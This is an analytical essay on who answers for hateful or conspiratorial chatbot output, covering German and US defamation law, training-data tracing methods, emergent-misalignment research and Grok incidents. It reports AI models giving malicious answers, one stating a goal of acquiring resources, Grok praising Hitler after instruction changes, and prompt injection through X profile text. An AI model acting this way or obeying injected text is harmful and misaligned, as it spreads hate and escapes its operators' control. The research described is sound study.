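In the Munich case, the model had invented a connection that no website asserted. A model that repeats a conspiracy theory from its training corpus does nearly the opposite. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, with web search turned off, whether the Holocaust happened, and the chatbot says in new wording that it was a hoax. Thousands of pages in its corpus may have made that claim. Would the Munich reasoning still make the answer the company's own?

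Some of the reasoning about Google's overviews carries over easily to a chatbot that denies the Holocaust. The chatbot produces the wording and structure of the argument itself, and the company controls the model at least as fully as Google controls its overviews. People also don't need such a chatbot to use the internet.

But the point the judges gave most weight no longer applies, because the claim does exist elsewhere, on a great many pages, even though the chatbot has linked to none of them. The argument about a missing remedy is also weaker, since whoever wrote those pages did deny the Holocaust, and a claimant or a prosecutor could in principle go after them. In practice that wouldn't help much, because silencing one author doesn't change the model. The Munich judges also thought Google could easily compare its overview with the pages behind it, but a company that compared its chatbot's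 denial with the training corpus would find plenty of support for it. The company would have to check the answer against the historical record instead, which is easy for the Holocaust and harder for a conspiracy theory that appeared last week.

None of this is likely to protect the company in Germany. The Munich order forbids Google to assert or spread the false claims, and a newspaper that repeats a rumour in its own words usually can't excuse itself by pointing out that others said it first. On the Hamburg court's simpler reasoning, a company that presents a statement under its chatbot's name has adopted it, whether the model invented the claim or learned it from many web pages. This reasoning is strongest for a public account such as Grok's. It should extend to an answer in a private chat, though the Hamburg judges didn't have to consider one.

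American law is less predictable on this point and could produce a perverse result. Under Volokh's concession, a company might be immune when its model accurately summarises what deniers have written but liable when the model embellishes it. The company's defence would then be strongest when the model copied a memorised hateful passage word for word. The Volokh Conspiracy cites an earlier decision in which an appeals court protected Google when it merely gave access to and reproduced an allegedly defamatory text.

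*Bouck* suggests a way around this. The idea of enormous weekly returns came from the scammers, and Meta's tool only reworded it, but Seeborg still regarded the new language as Meta's creation. By the same logic, a company whose model puts an old lie into new sentences has helped to develop the information "in part", wherever the lie came from. The company would also struggle to name another provider that supplied a sentence matching no page in its corpus. This seems the more sensible reading of the statute for generalised text, but no appeals court has adopted it, and a judge could reasonably prefer Volokh's distinction.

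There is good reason to keep some protection for summaries, because a chatbot that accurately reports a denier's claims and attributes them isn't affirming them. Courts would do better to ask whether the chatbot affirmed a claim or only reported it than to ask whether the content is new. German courts already come close to this when they ask how an ordinary reader would understand the statement.

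### Why the claimants have names

Starbuck, Campact and the Munich publisher all complained about chatbot text that named them. Whoever asked Grok for pictures of Jess Asato also named her, though that case relies on privacy law. This pattern is largely a result of how defamation works. Adams lists five things that a defamation claimant must establish in Delaware, and one is that the statement refers to the claimant. LG München I considered the same question before the merits and found that both companies could sue because the overviews had made them identifiable.

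A sentence calling the Holocaust a lie slanders millions of people but refers to no particular living person, which makes it very difficult to sue over in an American court. A survivor would have to show that readers took the statement to be about that survivor individually. Fraud suits don't have this requirement, which is why the investors in *Bouck* could sue over ads that never mentioned them. But fraud plaintiffs have to show that they relied on the falsehood and lost something by it, which readers of hateful text rarely can.

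Conspiracy theories vary more, and the more specific the theory, the better the chance that somebody can sue. Nobody has an obvious legal claim over a theory that the moon landing was faked, unless the chatbot accuses a particular engineer of taking part. Accusing a named shopkeeper of hiding kidnapped children is ordinary libel. The uncomfortable result is that a chatbot that falsely places one activist at a riot exposes its maker to more legal danger than one that tells a million people that the Jews control the weather.

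Hate-speech law exists partly to fill this gap, and it differs sharply between countries. The United States has no general ban on hateful speech. The First Amendment protects most of it, with exceptions such as true threats and incitement to immediate violence, and Holocaust denial on its own is lawful. If a court found that such lawful words were the company's own, it would therefore change little, because the company was entitled to say them.

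Denying the Holocaust in public is a crime in Germany and France. The authorities can act without a named victim, and French prosecutors have investigated Grok's output. German law also gives some individuals a civil claim. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for a man whose Jewish grandfather had been murdered at Auschwitz. It held that denying the murder of the Jews violates the personality rights of everyone of Jewish descent living in the country. Campact and the Munich publisher relied on a related right held by organisations. Combined with the Hamburg reasoning, the 1979 decision could allow a descendant of Holocaust victims to demand that xAI stop Grok from posting denial, even if Grok had never named that descendant.

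A criminal case is harder to build. The German offence covers denial in public or at a meeting, in a manner likely to disturb the public peace. A reply from Grok that anyone on X can read is plainly public, but an answer in a private chat may not be. Prosecutors would also normally need a person who acted intentionally. A user who asks for denial and posts it fits that description, but an engineer who left a forum in the training corpus three years earlier probably doesn't, unless evidence shows that they knew what the model was producing and let it continue. As with Starbuck's letters to Google, much would depend on who had complained and when.

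## Can the output be traced to the training data?

Suppose an engineer leaves a Holocaust-denial forum in the training data, and a chatbot later denies the Holocaust. It makes sense to blame the engineer, or the people who posted on the forum, only if the forum influenced the answer. But companies seldom show outsiders their training data, so researchers have often had to look for the connection without it.

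### Testing GPT-2 without its corpus

The experiment in which GPT-2 continued "The Holocaust is" with denial covered 17 topics. Levy and colleagues began with 257 Wikipedia pages on conspiracy theories and asked ten paid workers about each page's subject. They kept the subjects about which at least six workers had heard a conspiracy theory, including the moon landing, the death of Marilyn Monroe and the Sandy Hook school shooting. For each topic they wrote a neutral opening, such as "The Earth is" instead of "Flat Earth is", to avoid leading the model into the theory. GPT-2 then continued each opening 20 times, producing 340 outputs for each model version and setting they tried.

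Seven raters compared each output with a passage describing the known theories about its topic, then voted on whether the output affirmed any of them. Each yes added a point and each no subtracted one. The researchers kept outputs that scored two or more, which required at least five yes votes, and then checked those by hand.

At the default temperature of 1, larger versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 affirmed a conspiracy theory more often. The large version, with 762 million parameters, did so in nearly 10% of its outputs, or about 33 of 340. The medium version, with 345 million parameters, did so in about 17 outputs, and the small version, with 117 million, in about 4, or a little over 1%.

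Levy and colleagues concluded that larger models memorise more conspiracy theories, and they list smaller models among their remedies. But larger models also write more coherently, and a garbled output can't affirm a theory, so part of the difference may reflect fluency rather than memorisation. The study also used only one opening per topic, so a few topics could account for much of the total.

The rise in conspiracy theories at lower temperatures came from six topics: UFOs, 9/11, the Holocaust, the flat Earth, the Illuminati and the moon landing. But the share of conspiracy theories fell slightly when the model always output its most likely token, apparently because the most likely continuation for some topics was ordinary information.

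The researchers couldn't search GPT-2's corpus, so they used Google as a substitute. They gave the large model the opening "The conspiracy theory is that", collected 5,000 continuations at each of three temperatures, and kept the first sentence of each. A script looked up every sentence on Google and scored how closely its wording matched the first page of results. They then compared these scores with the model's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model. If a sentence has $n$ tokens and the model gives the whole sentence a probability of $P$, then

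$$\text{perplexity} = P^{-1/n}$$

A sentence has a perplexity of 2 if the model assigned each token a probability of 50 per cent, and about 1.1 if it assigned each token 90 per cent.

Sentences with low perplexity tended to match Google's results closely. This relationship was much weaker at a temperature of 1, where the model probably made up more of what it wrote. At the lower temperatures, it was weaker for the smaller models than for the larger ones.

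This is what one would expect if GPT-2 had learned the theories from the web, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google's 2021 results were not GPT-2's training corpus, and some of the pages may not have existed when OpenAI collected it. A sentence made of stock phrases would also score well on both measures, even if the theory had never appeared in the training data. The scores can't show how much GPT-2 copied, because the researchers counted memorised and generalised text together. GPT-2 is also a seven-year-old base model, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often a current chatbot affirms a conspiracy theory.

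Its successor, GPT-3, could answer detailed questions about extremist groups. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, asked it about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about a cabal of satanic elites, and got answers that were mostly neutral and accurate. When they put three slanted questions and answers in front of the same questions, the answers became consistently conspiratorial. (With GPT-2, they had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to get convincing extremist text.)

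Both tests used the same model, GPT-3. It had evidently learned both the QAnon theory and neutral accounts of it, and the prompt determined which it produced. So proving that QAnon material was in the training data would not explain why GPT-3 affirmed the theory in one conversation and described it neutrally in another.

### Searching for the same words

With an open corpus, one can at least look. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches everything an Olmo model learned from, including its post-training data, for passages that match the model's answer. For the largest of the three models it covered, that meant 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search has five steps:

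1. The program finds the stretches of the answer that appear word for word somewhere in the corpus, and takes the longest version of each. A stretch can't run on past the end of a sentence or begin halfway through a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To score a stretch, it looks up what share of the corpus each token makes up and multiplies the shares together. The lowest scores win.
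3. For each remaining stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents that contain it. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the user's question and the model's answer as a whole.

The scoring in step 2 favours rare words as well as long stretches. Suppose one stretch has four words that each make up 1 per cent of the corpus. Its score is $0.01^4$, or one in 100 million. A stretch of two words that each make up a millionth of the corpus scores one in a trillion, so the program would choose the shorter stretch.

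Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take too long, so the program uses an index. The index lists every position in the corpus in a kind of alphabetical order, according to the text that follows each position. To find a phrase, the program goes to the middle of the list, discards the half where the phrase can't be, and repeats with the other half. This takes about 40 rounds. The program traces a typical answer of 458 tokens in about four and a half seconds.

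If Olmo produced a sentence of Holocaust denial and OLMoTrace found twelve words of it on a forum page, the match would be well worth knowing about, but it wouldn't prove that the model got the sentence from that page. Hundreds of other pages might contain the same words, and the user would see only ten of them. Some could be museum pages that quote a denier's slogan to refute it. The OLMoTrace paper warns against treating the documents the tool finds as causes of the output. In GPT-4o's relevance ratings, about 37% of the documents ranked first were off topic or too general.

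A failed search doesn't rule out the training data as the source either, because text the model has generalised matches no passage, and even small changes of wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code, which is harder to reword than prose, after renaming the variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other documents shared, so the true source no longer came first. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another tool on a measure of how high each ranked the true source.

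A model can reproduce a passage exactly even if its training corpus contained no exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 25 tokens of passages from their training corpora and noted which passages the models finished word for word. The researchers then deleted those passages and trained new models from scratch. The new models still finished about 40% of the deleted passages. In some cases, a nearly identical copy or shorter pieces of the passage remained in the corpus. Other passages were predictable, such as a sequence of numbers. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

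The same researchers showed that someone could exploit this. They fine-tuned a model on specially altered pieces of a text, and it recited the text even though no long stretch of it appeared in the training data. A propagandist who plants text for models to learn could use the same trick, and an investigator who searched only for long exact matches would not find the planted text.

### Calculating a document's influence

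To decide who is responsible, it would be more useful to know how the output would have changed without a particular document. Training the model again without that document would show this, but repeating the process billions of times is impractical. An influence function estimates the answer from the finished model.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from what would happen if the corpus contained one more copy of a document $z$. The estimated effect on an output is

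$$\Delta(z) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\Delta(z)$ is the change in $f$, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the output. Removing a copy has the same effect in the other direction. The terms on the right are as follows:

- $N$ is the number of documents in the corpus. One document counts for less in a bigger corpus.
- $L(z)$ is the model's error in predicting the document, and $\nabla L(z)$ records how fast that error grows as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters so as to reduce the error, which is why there is a minus sign.
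- $H$, called the Hessian, records how sharply the average error over the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the parameters in place, and multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, shrinks the effect of this one.
- $\nabla f$ records how fast $f$ rises as each parameter increases. (The $\top$ only means that one multiplies the lists together term by term and adds up the results.)

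With a single parameter, this calculation is simple arithmetic. If the corpus has 1,000 documents, $\nabla L(z)$ is −2, $H$ is 4 and $\nabla f$ is 10, then $\Delta(z)$ is 0.005, so one more copy of the document would make the output about 0.5 per cent more probable. If the error curved ten times as sharply, $H$ would be 40 and the effect would be a tenth as large. In a real model, $H$ has billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

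Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot writes a new sentence accusing Holocaust survivors of making up their testimony. An exact search of the corpus finds only short phrases such as "after the war". But 2,000 pages make similar accusations in different words, and each has an influence of 0.003 on the sentence. Together they add 6 to the logarithm of its probability, which multiplies the probability by $e^6$, or about 400. This raises the sentence's probability from one in four million to one in 10,000.

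Removing any one of those pages would lower the probability by only 0.3 per cent, and removing 20 would lower it by about 6 per cent. No single writer of those pages made a noticeable difference to the chatbot, but whoever decided to keep pages of that kind in the corpus made a 400-fold difference. If influence is spread out like this, the choice of filter will usually matter much more than any single author.

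The sum is rougher than it looks, because the formula estimates the effect of a tiny change to the corpus, and removing 2,000 pages isn't tiny. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that such methods can miss effects that documents have only as a group.

### What influence functions have found

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, and the results were broadly similar to the example. Few passages had an influence above 0.1 on any output, and none reached 1 for the eight outputs they plotted. But in a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output.

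They also looked for copying and, apart from famous quotations, found no clear case in which Anthropic's assistant had taken a whole sentence from the corpus. The method does seem able to detect copying. When they tested it on six well-known passages, including part of the Gettysburg Address, the most influential documents always contained the exact words.

In one of the more sinister outputs, an early version of the assistant said that its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire as many resources as possible. For the largest model, the most influential passages were nearly all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. The writers were warning against the behaviour that their articles apparently helped the model to imitate. In the same way, a historian who sets out the deniers' arguments to refute them could have some influence on a chatbot's denial. Blaming the historian would be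 absurd, so a high influence score can't be enough to make an author answerable.

The measured influence of a claim also depended on its phrasing. The researchers invented a country and its president. A training sentence that gave the office first and then the name strongly influenced a prompt in the same order, but nearly all of the effect disappeared with the order reversed. Two forum posts that make the same accusation could therefore get quite different influence scores.

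The study was also limited because the researchers searched only a fraction of the corpus and analysed only some of each model's parameters. They calculated influence using models that had only been pretrained, although the outputs came from an assistant that had also been post-trained.

The pages that spell out a conspiracy theory may not be the ones that did most to make a model repeat it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared an influence method with ordinary keyword search across all 160 billion tokens of C4, the filtered version of Common Crawl, for a model with 8 billion parameters. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact. The influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce the fact, which the researchers checked by training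 the model for one more step on each passage. Some of the most influential passages didn't state the fact and only made a name or a type of answer more familiar to the model. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the method performed badly on most of their tasks. One reason is that the approximations become rough in large models. A more basic reason is that the formula tracks changes in the parameters, and these changes don't always affect what the model writes.

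The test by Sindlinger and colleagues is probably the fairest, because they knew the right answer in advance. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one model with the sentences that had it and another with all of those sentences removed, to check that the model learned the property from them. Then they tested whether influence functions would identify those sentences. On average the top-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always have the property. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text. The test also requires a property that is found in particular sentences, so it suits a rule of grammar much better than an ideology.

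In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the model's output. They adjust the model slightly to make the text it produced more likely, then less likely, and see which training documents it becomes better or worse at predicting. They report better results than earlier methods, but still call the task "a fundamental open problem".

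Someone with the corpus, the model and a lot of computing power can therefore make a reasonable case that a certain kind of page contributed to an output. It is much harder to show that a particular page did, unless the model copied a long passage from it. (Whether either would satisfy a court is a separate matter.)

### Malicious answers from data without any malice in it

The last stretch of training can bring out malicious answers even when its data contains none. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests in which the sample answers contained security flaws. As Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues recount in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even argued for enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

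Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance alone for ten quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank.

To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or style. One feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up in ordinary GPT-4o made the answers malicious, and turning it down in the misaligned models largely removed the malice. The web pages they found that strongly activated the feature contained mostly toxic speech by morally dubious characters. These pages came from WebText, GPT-2's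 training corpus, not from GPT-4o's own training data.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including nasty ones, because people on the web write about them and sometimes write like them. In their explanation, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the whole nasty character, including its other habits, because such a character would give bad advice.

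The main score in these experiments measured malice in general and didn't single out hatred of a group. It counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. The strongest feature responds to toxic speech, so hateful answers are probably part of the pattern, but it's unclear how large a part.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace such features back to the web. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, which made between 17% and 35% of the answers to a set of test questions misaligned. They then identified the features responsible and ran a million web pages through the models to see which pages activated those features. Many of these pages were about fictional villains or people dominating others, and some were sarcastic blog posts on a wide range of subjects. A search of the corpus for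 hate speech would have missed much of this material.

They then fine-tuned models on the pages they had found, tidied up and arranged as answers to questions. This produced few misaligned answers, at most 4.6%, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. When they used new questions and answers that a language model had written with the pages as inspiration, the rate rose to 10.4%, and fewer than a tenth of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning the same model on questions and answers made in the same way from random pages gave 4.0%. So both the subject matter of the pages and its conversion into chatbot-style exchanges had an effect.

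This does not show where the features came from. The models' training data is secret, so the million pages are a stand-in for it. A page can also activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning helps to predict how well aligned its answers will be afterwards, which offers some indirect support for the idea that earlier training matters.

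The effect may also be less common than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping the fine-tuning early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. It also cites evidence that the scores shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers or the threshold changes.

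### Did the corpus do it?

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model to answer customers' questions about medicines, using a batch of answers that a careless contractor got wrong. The chatbot starts abusing people. The company searches its own data for hateful text and finds none. The developer of the original model searches the pretraining corpus and finds many villains in fan fiction, but the model had trained on those stories and still behaved well before the company fine-tuned it.

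The pretraining corpus caused the abuse in the sense that the model would have had no such character to imitate if the corpus hadn't contained one. But that doesn't explain why the character appeared now. Pretraining made the abuse possible and the bad medical answers made it likely, much as the slanted questions did with GPT-3 and QAnon. The company can't clear itself by proving that its own data contained no hatred, because it is a known danger that wrong answers can be enough to cause the abuse. The developer has a better excuse, at least if it released a safe model and had warned customers about the effect.

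A company that tests its chatbot after each round of training has a fair chance of catching and repairing misalignment of this kind without ever learning which web page caused it. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers in the training data were wrong. The telltale feature became more active at only 5%, before the answers showed any change. They also took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed almost all of the misalignment.

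## Documented incidents and what caused them

Researchers who deliberately made models misaligned knew exactly what they had trained them on. The best-known public incidents involve Grok, but xAI hasn't given outsiders access to its training corpus or logs, so they have had to infer the causes from the posts, their timing and the company's statements. An older case is much easier to explain because one person chose the training data and disclosed it publicly.

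### A model trained on 4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a notorious board on the anonymous forum 4chan. Academics had collected the posts over about three and a half years and published them as a dataset. That June, Kilcher had the new model, GPT-4chan, post on /pol/ without telling users there that it was a language model. It wrote like the board's users, insulting whole groups of people.

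The choice of training data was plainly the cause. GPT-J already wrote fluent English, and Kilcher's 134.5 million posts taught it to write like /pol/. Kilcher can't have read more than a small fraction of them, but the board's reputation was enough to predict the result. Larger companies can also often foresee what a batch of text will teach a model if they know where it came from, even if nobody has read it.

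Responsibility is also unusually easy to assign, since Kilcher chose the corpus, trained the model and ran the bot. The academics who had published the posts didn't train a model on them or post its output to the board. In Kilcher's defence, the experiment was meant to test the model in a real setting and start a debate about such systems, and its first readers were people who already used /pol/. But they hadn't agreed to take part, and Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where anyone could download it. After its chief executive joined the discussion, Hugging Face restricted access to the model and later removed it. More than 300 technology experts signed a petition condemning Kilcher's actions.

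### South Africa, in answers about baseball

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate. Grok's reply didn't mention baseball. It called the genocide claim "highly debated", cited high murder rates among white farmers and an anti-apartheid song, and added that South African courts had dismissed the story as "imagined".

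That reply does not affirm the theory, but it presents a claim without good evidence as an open question to someone who had asked about sport.

The next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt. Its statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, said that someone had bypassed the company's review process and changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

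The Australian Online Hate Prevention Institute's *When AI goes full Nazi* instead attributes the episode to Grok "apparently being given training data from far-right conspiracy sites", but cites no evidence. David Harris, who lectures on AI ethics at Berkeley, said that outsiders might have poisoned Grok's data or that someone at the company might have biased it deliberately.

xAI's account fits the facts much better. A model that had absorbed too many conspiracy pages about South Africa would be expected to give bad answers about South Africa. It would have no particular reason to bring the subject up when someone asked about baseball, Medicaid or the new pope, whereas a standing instruction reaches the model with every question. The timing also points to the prompt. The replies started suddenly and stopped within hours, and a company can edit a prompt in minutes but can't usually retrain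 a large model in an afternoon. Only a month earlier, Grok had answered a post by Musk by saying that no trustworthy sources backed the genocide claim.

Independent researchers also reproduced the behaviour, according to The Conversation's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*. They put an instruction before ordinary questions, telling the model to treat the genocide claims as true and to cite the song, and got similar replies. This shows that an instruction was enough to cause such an episode, but not that xAI's prompt contained those words.

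Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. A chatbot's account of its own training is very weak evidence, but its account of its instructions is somewhat better, because the system prompt is part of its input and it can copy from it. Earlier, in February 2025, Grok had told users about an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, confirmed that an employee had added that instruction.

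It is fairly clear that a change to the prompt caused the incident, but not who made it. Many reports mention a "rogue employee", and The Conversation attributes that explanation to the company. The phrase comes from a joking reply by Grok and doesn't appear in the company statement that VentureBeat reprinted, although the company does promise there to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, which made people suspicious, but nobody has published evidence of who changed the prompt or why.

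This gap matters less than it might seem to the question of who answers for the replies, because xAI decided who could edit the prompt and how many colleagues had to approve a change. "Unauthorized" describes a dispute between xAI and someone with access to its systems, and the people who read the replies had no part in it. Babuschkin had already blamed one employee for the February instruction, so the company knew that a single person could slip a political instruction into Grok.

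### Doubts about the Holocaust

Within days of the previous incident, Grok answered a question about the Holocaust by giving the figure of about six million murdered Jews, then adding, "I'm skeptical of these figures without primary evidence." The reply also suggested that the numbers could have been manipulated for political reasons, but called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable". Historians have an enormous amount of primary evidence for the figure, and casting doubt on it is a familiar form of Holocaust denial.

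The explanation that a programming error connected with the May 14 change was to blame came from Grok's output. Some news reports treat it as xAI's explanation, but The Decoder (2025) noted at the time that the company hadn't clarified whether there was a connection.

An instruction to distrust the mainstream account of South Africa might have spilled over into other subjects, but nothing xAI published explains how it would have led Grok to doubt the Holocaust death toll. Grok also kept claiming that academics were still debating the toll after it announced that the error was fixed. Academics are not debating it in the sense a denier means. The user had asked about the Holocaust, and Grok answered with an argument that deniers have posted on the web for decades. The training data, or whatever Grok found in a live search, is therefore a more plausible cause here than in the baseball case.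 Of the Grok incidents, this one looks most like text learned from training data, and it is also one of the least explained.

### Sixteen hours in July

Two months later, Grok praised Hitler. A troll account on X using the name Cindy Steinberg had described children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas as "future fascists". Grok attached the name to a woman in a video and commented on the surname with "every damn time", a phrase antisemites use to blame Jews for whatever has gone wrong. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the same video to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the flood.

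A user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok replied, "Adolf Hitler, no question." When another user asked why Hitler would be effective, it recommended rounding people up and "camps and worse". It also began calling itself MechaHitler, after a villain in the video game *Wolfenstein*.

Musk's explanation, on July 9, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Two days later xAI published a longer one, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to some code upstream of the bot had brought back an old set of instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours. xAI's engineers found the harmful lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing how the replies change. They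 blamed three:

- The first told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to worry about offending the politically correct.
- Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
- The last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

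The two explanations overlap, because a bot told to mirror users will be too compliant with them, but Musk's version leaves out who told it to. His version is partly true, since NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and anyone who did that is responsible for trying. But it doesn't explain the posts that started the trouble. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called the company's explanations "easily falsified". Johnston pointed out that in one of the most widely shared threads, nobody had posted anything bigoted before Grok did, and several users argued with it to no effect.

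Johnston's example nearly rules out Musk's explanation as a complete account, but it weakens xAI's less. A bot that mirrors its users shouldn't turn antisemitic in a thread where people are objecting to antisemitism, so the second line can't have caused the failure there. But the first line doesn't depend on a bigoted user and could have been enough to cause it.

NPR and Czopek both connect the posts with an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI had added it to Grok's published system prompt over the July 4 weekend and removed it on July 8. It isn't among the three lines that xAI later blamed. The New York Times reported that xAI put the instruction back on July 15. If so, and Grok didn't start praising Hitler again, the instruction probably wasn't enough to cause the posts by itself.

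The new sentence in Grok's instructions may still have contributed. The old instructions had presumably been in use earlier, when Grok hadn't called itself MechaHitler. Possibly they did damage only in combination with the new sentence or a newer version of the model. Outsiders have only xAI's word for which lines mattered, but xAI could settle this by rerunning its ablations in public.

xAI's own timeline is awkward for the company, which had promised after the South Africa episode to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The faulty update went live at 11 p.m. and ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. The company says it noticed the bad replies in the morning, so Grok went on posting for at least about three hours after that.

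### A meme, and a loophole

On July 15 xAI explained a separate MechaHitler incident involving Grok 4, a new model it had released on July 9. Willison quotes the company's statement that when users asked for Grok's surname, the model didn't have one, so it searched the web and found the "viral meme" about MechaHitler. The meme came from Grok's July 8 posts on X. Within about a week, that output had spread to the rest of the web and back into Grok's answers without any new training.

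xAI fixed this by changing the prompt, and didn't need to retrain the model either. It would be unfair to blame the users who spread the meme, because they were mostly making fun of Grok or warning people about it. xAI had built a system that searched the web for its own name and repeated what it found as fact.

Users played a larger part in an incident in August 2026. They found that Grok could treat text in an X user's profile as an instruction, and used this to make it post offensive messages, including a baseless accusation against Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026) describes the trick as exploiting a loophole. Security researchers call it prompt injection. Musk's complaint about manipulation fits this case far better than it fits July 2025, because the users chose the accusation. xAI is still responsible for the loophole, since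 it decided that Grok would read strangers' profiles and failed to keep their contents separate from Grok's instructions.

### What the instructions drew on

xAI stressed that the faulty July code was "independent of the underlying language model". This is true in the sense that nobody had changed the model's weights that week. It doesn't follow that the model had nothing to do with it. None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or surnames. Grok had either learned the connection between a Jewish-sounding surname and "every damn time" in training or found it in posts on X.

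Both sources are likely. CBS News reported that Grok seemed to be pulling information from far-right troll accounts and kept bringing up the fictional Steinberg even after admitting its mistake. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, which are often full of conspiracy theories. Mahadevan added that a single sentence in the prompt can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers.

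The instruction and the corpus can each be responsible for nearly all of the hateful text at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that xAI could run four versions of Grok through the same thousand threads and count the hateful replies:

| | Ordinary instructions | Faulty instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus without antisemitic text | 0 | 2 |
| Corpus with antisemitic text | 1 | 50 |

The last version, with both faults, produces 50 hateful replies. Ordinary instructions would have prevented 49 of them (98 per cent), and a cleaner corpus would have prevented 48 (96 per cent). The engineer who wrote the instructions and whoever chose the corpus can each truthfully say that fixing the other's fault would have prevented almost all of the replies. The percentages add up to 194, so they can't be treated as the share that each person caused.

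Grok had the same weights on July 6 and didn't praise Hitler, so the instructions explain why it did on July 8. Rival chatbots have also learned from web text that includes a good deal of Nazi propaganda, and they weren't praising Hitler that week. The corpus is therefore unlikely to explain why Grok did and they didn't, unless xAI's was much worse than theirs. Post-training could explain part of the difference, because a model firmly trained against endorsing genocide should not recommend camps when instructed to "tell it like it is."

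Musk had given people more reason to suspect Grok's training data. In June 2025 he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. Czopek found that the replies included claims that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths and that Michelle Obama is a man. Musk had also talked about rewriting "the entire corpus of human knowledge". If xAI trained Grok on those replies without checking them, it would be at fault in much the same way as someone who trains a model on /pol/. But his request doesn't prove that xAI used any of the replies to train the version of Grok that praised Hitler two weeks later.

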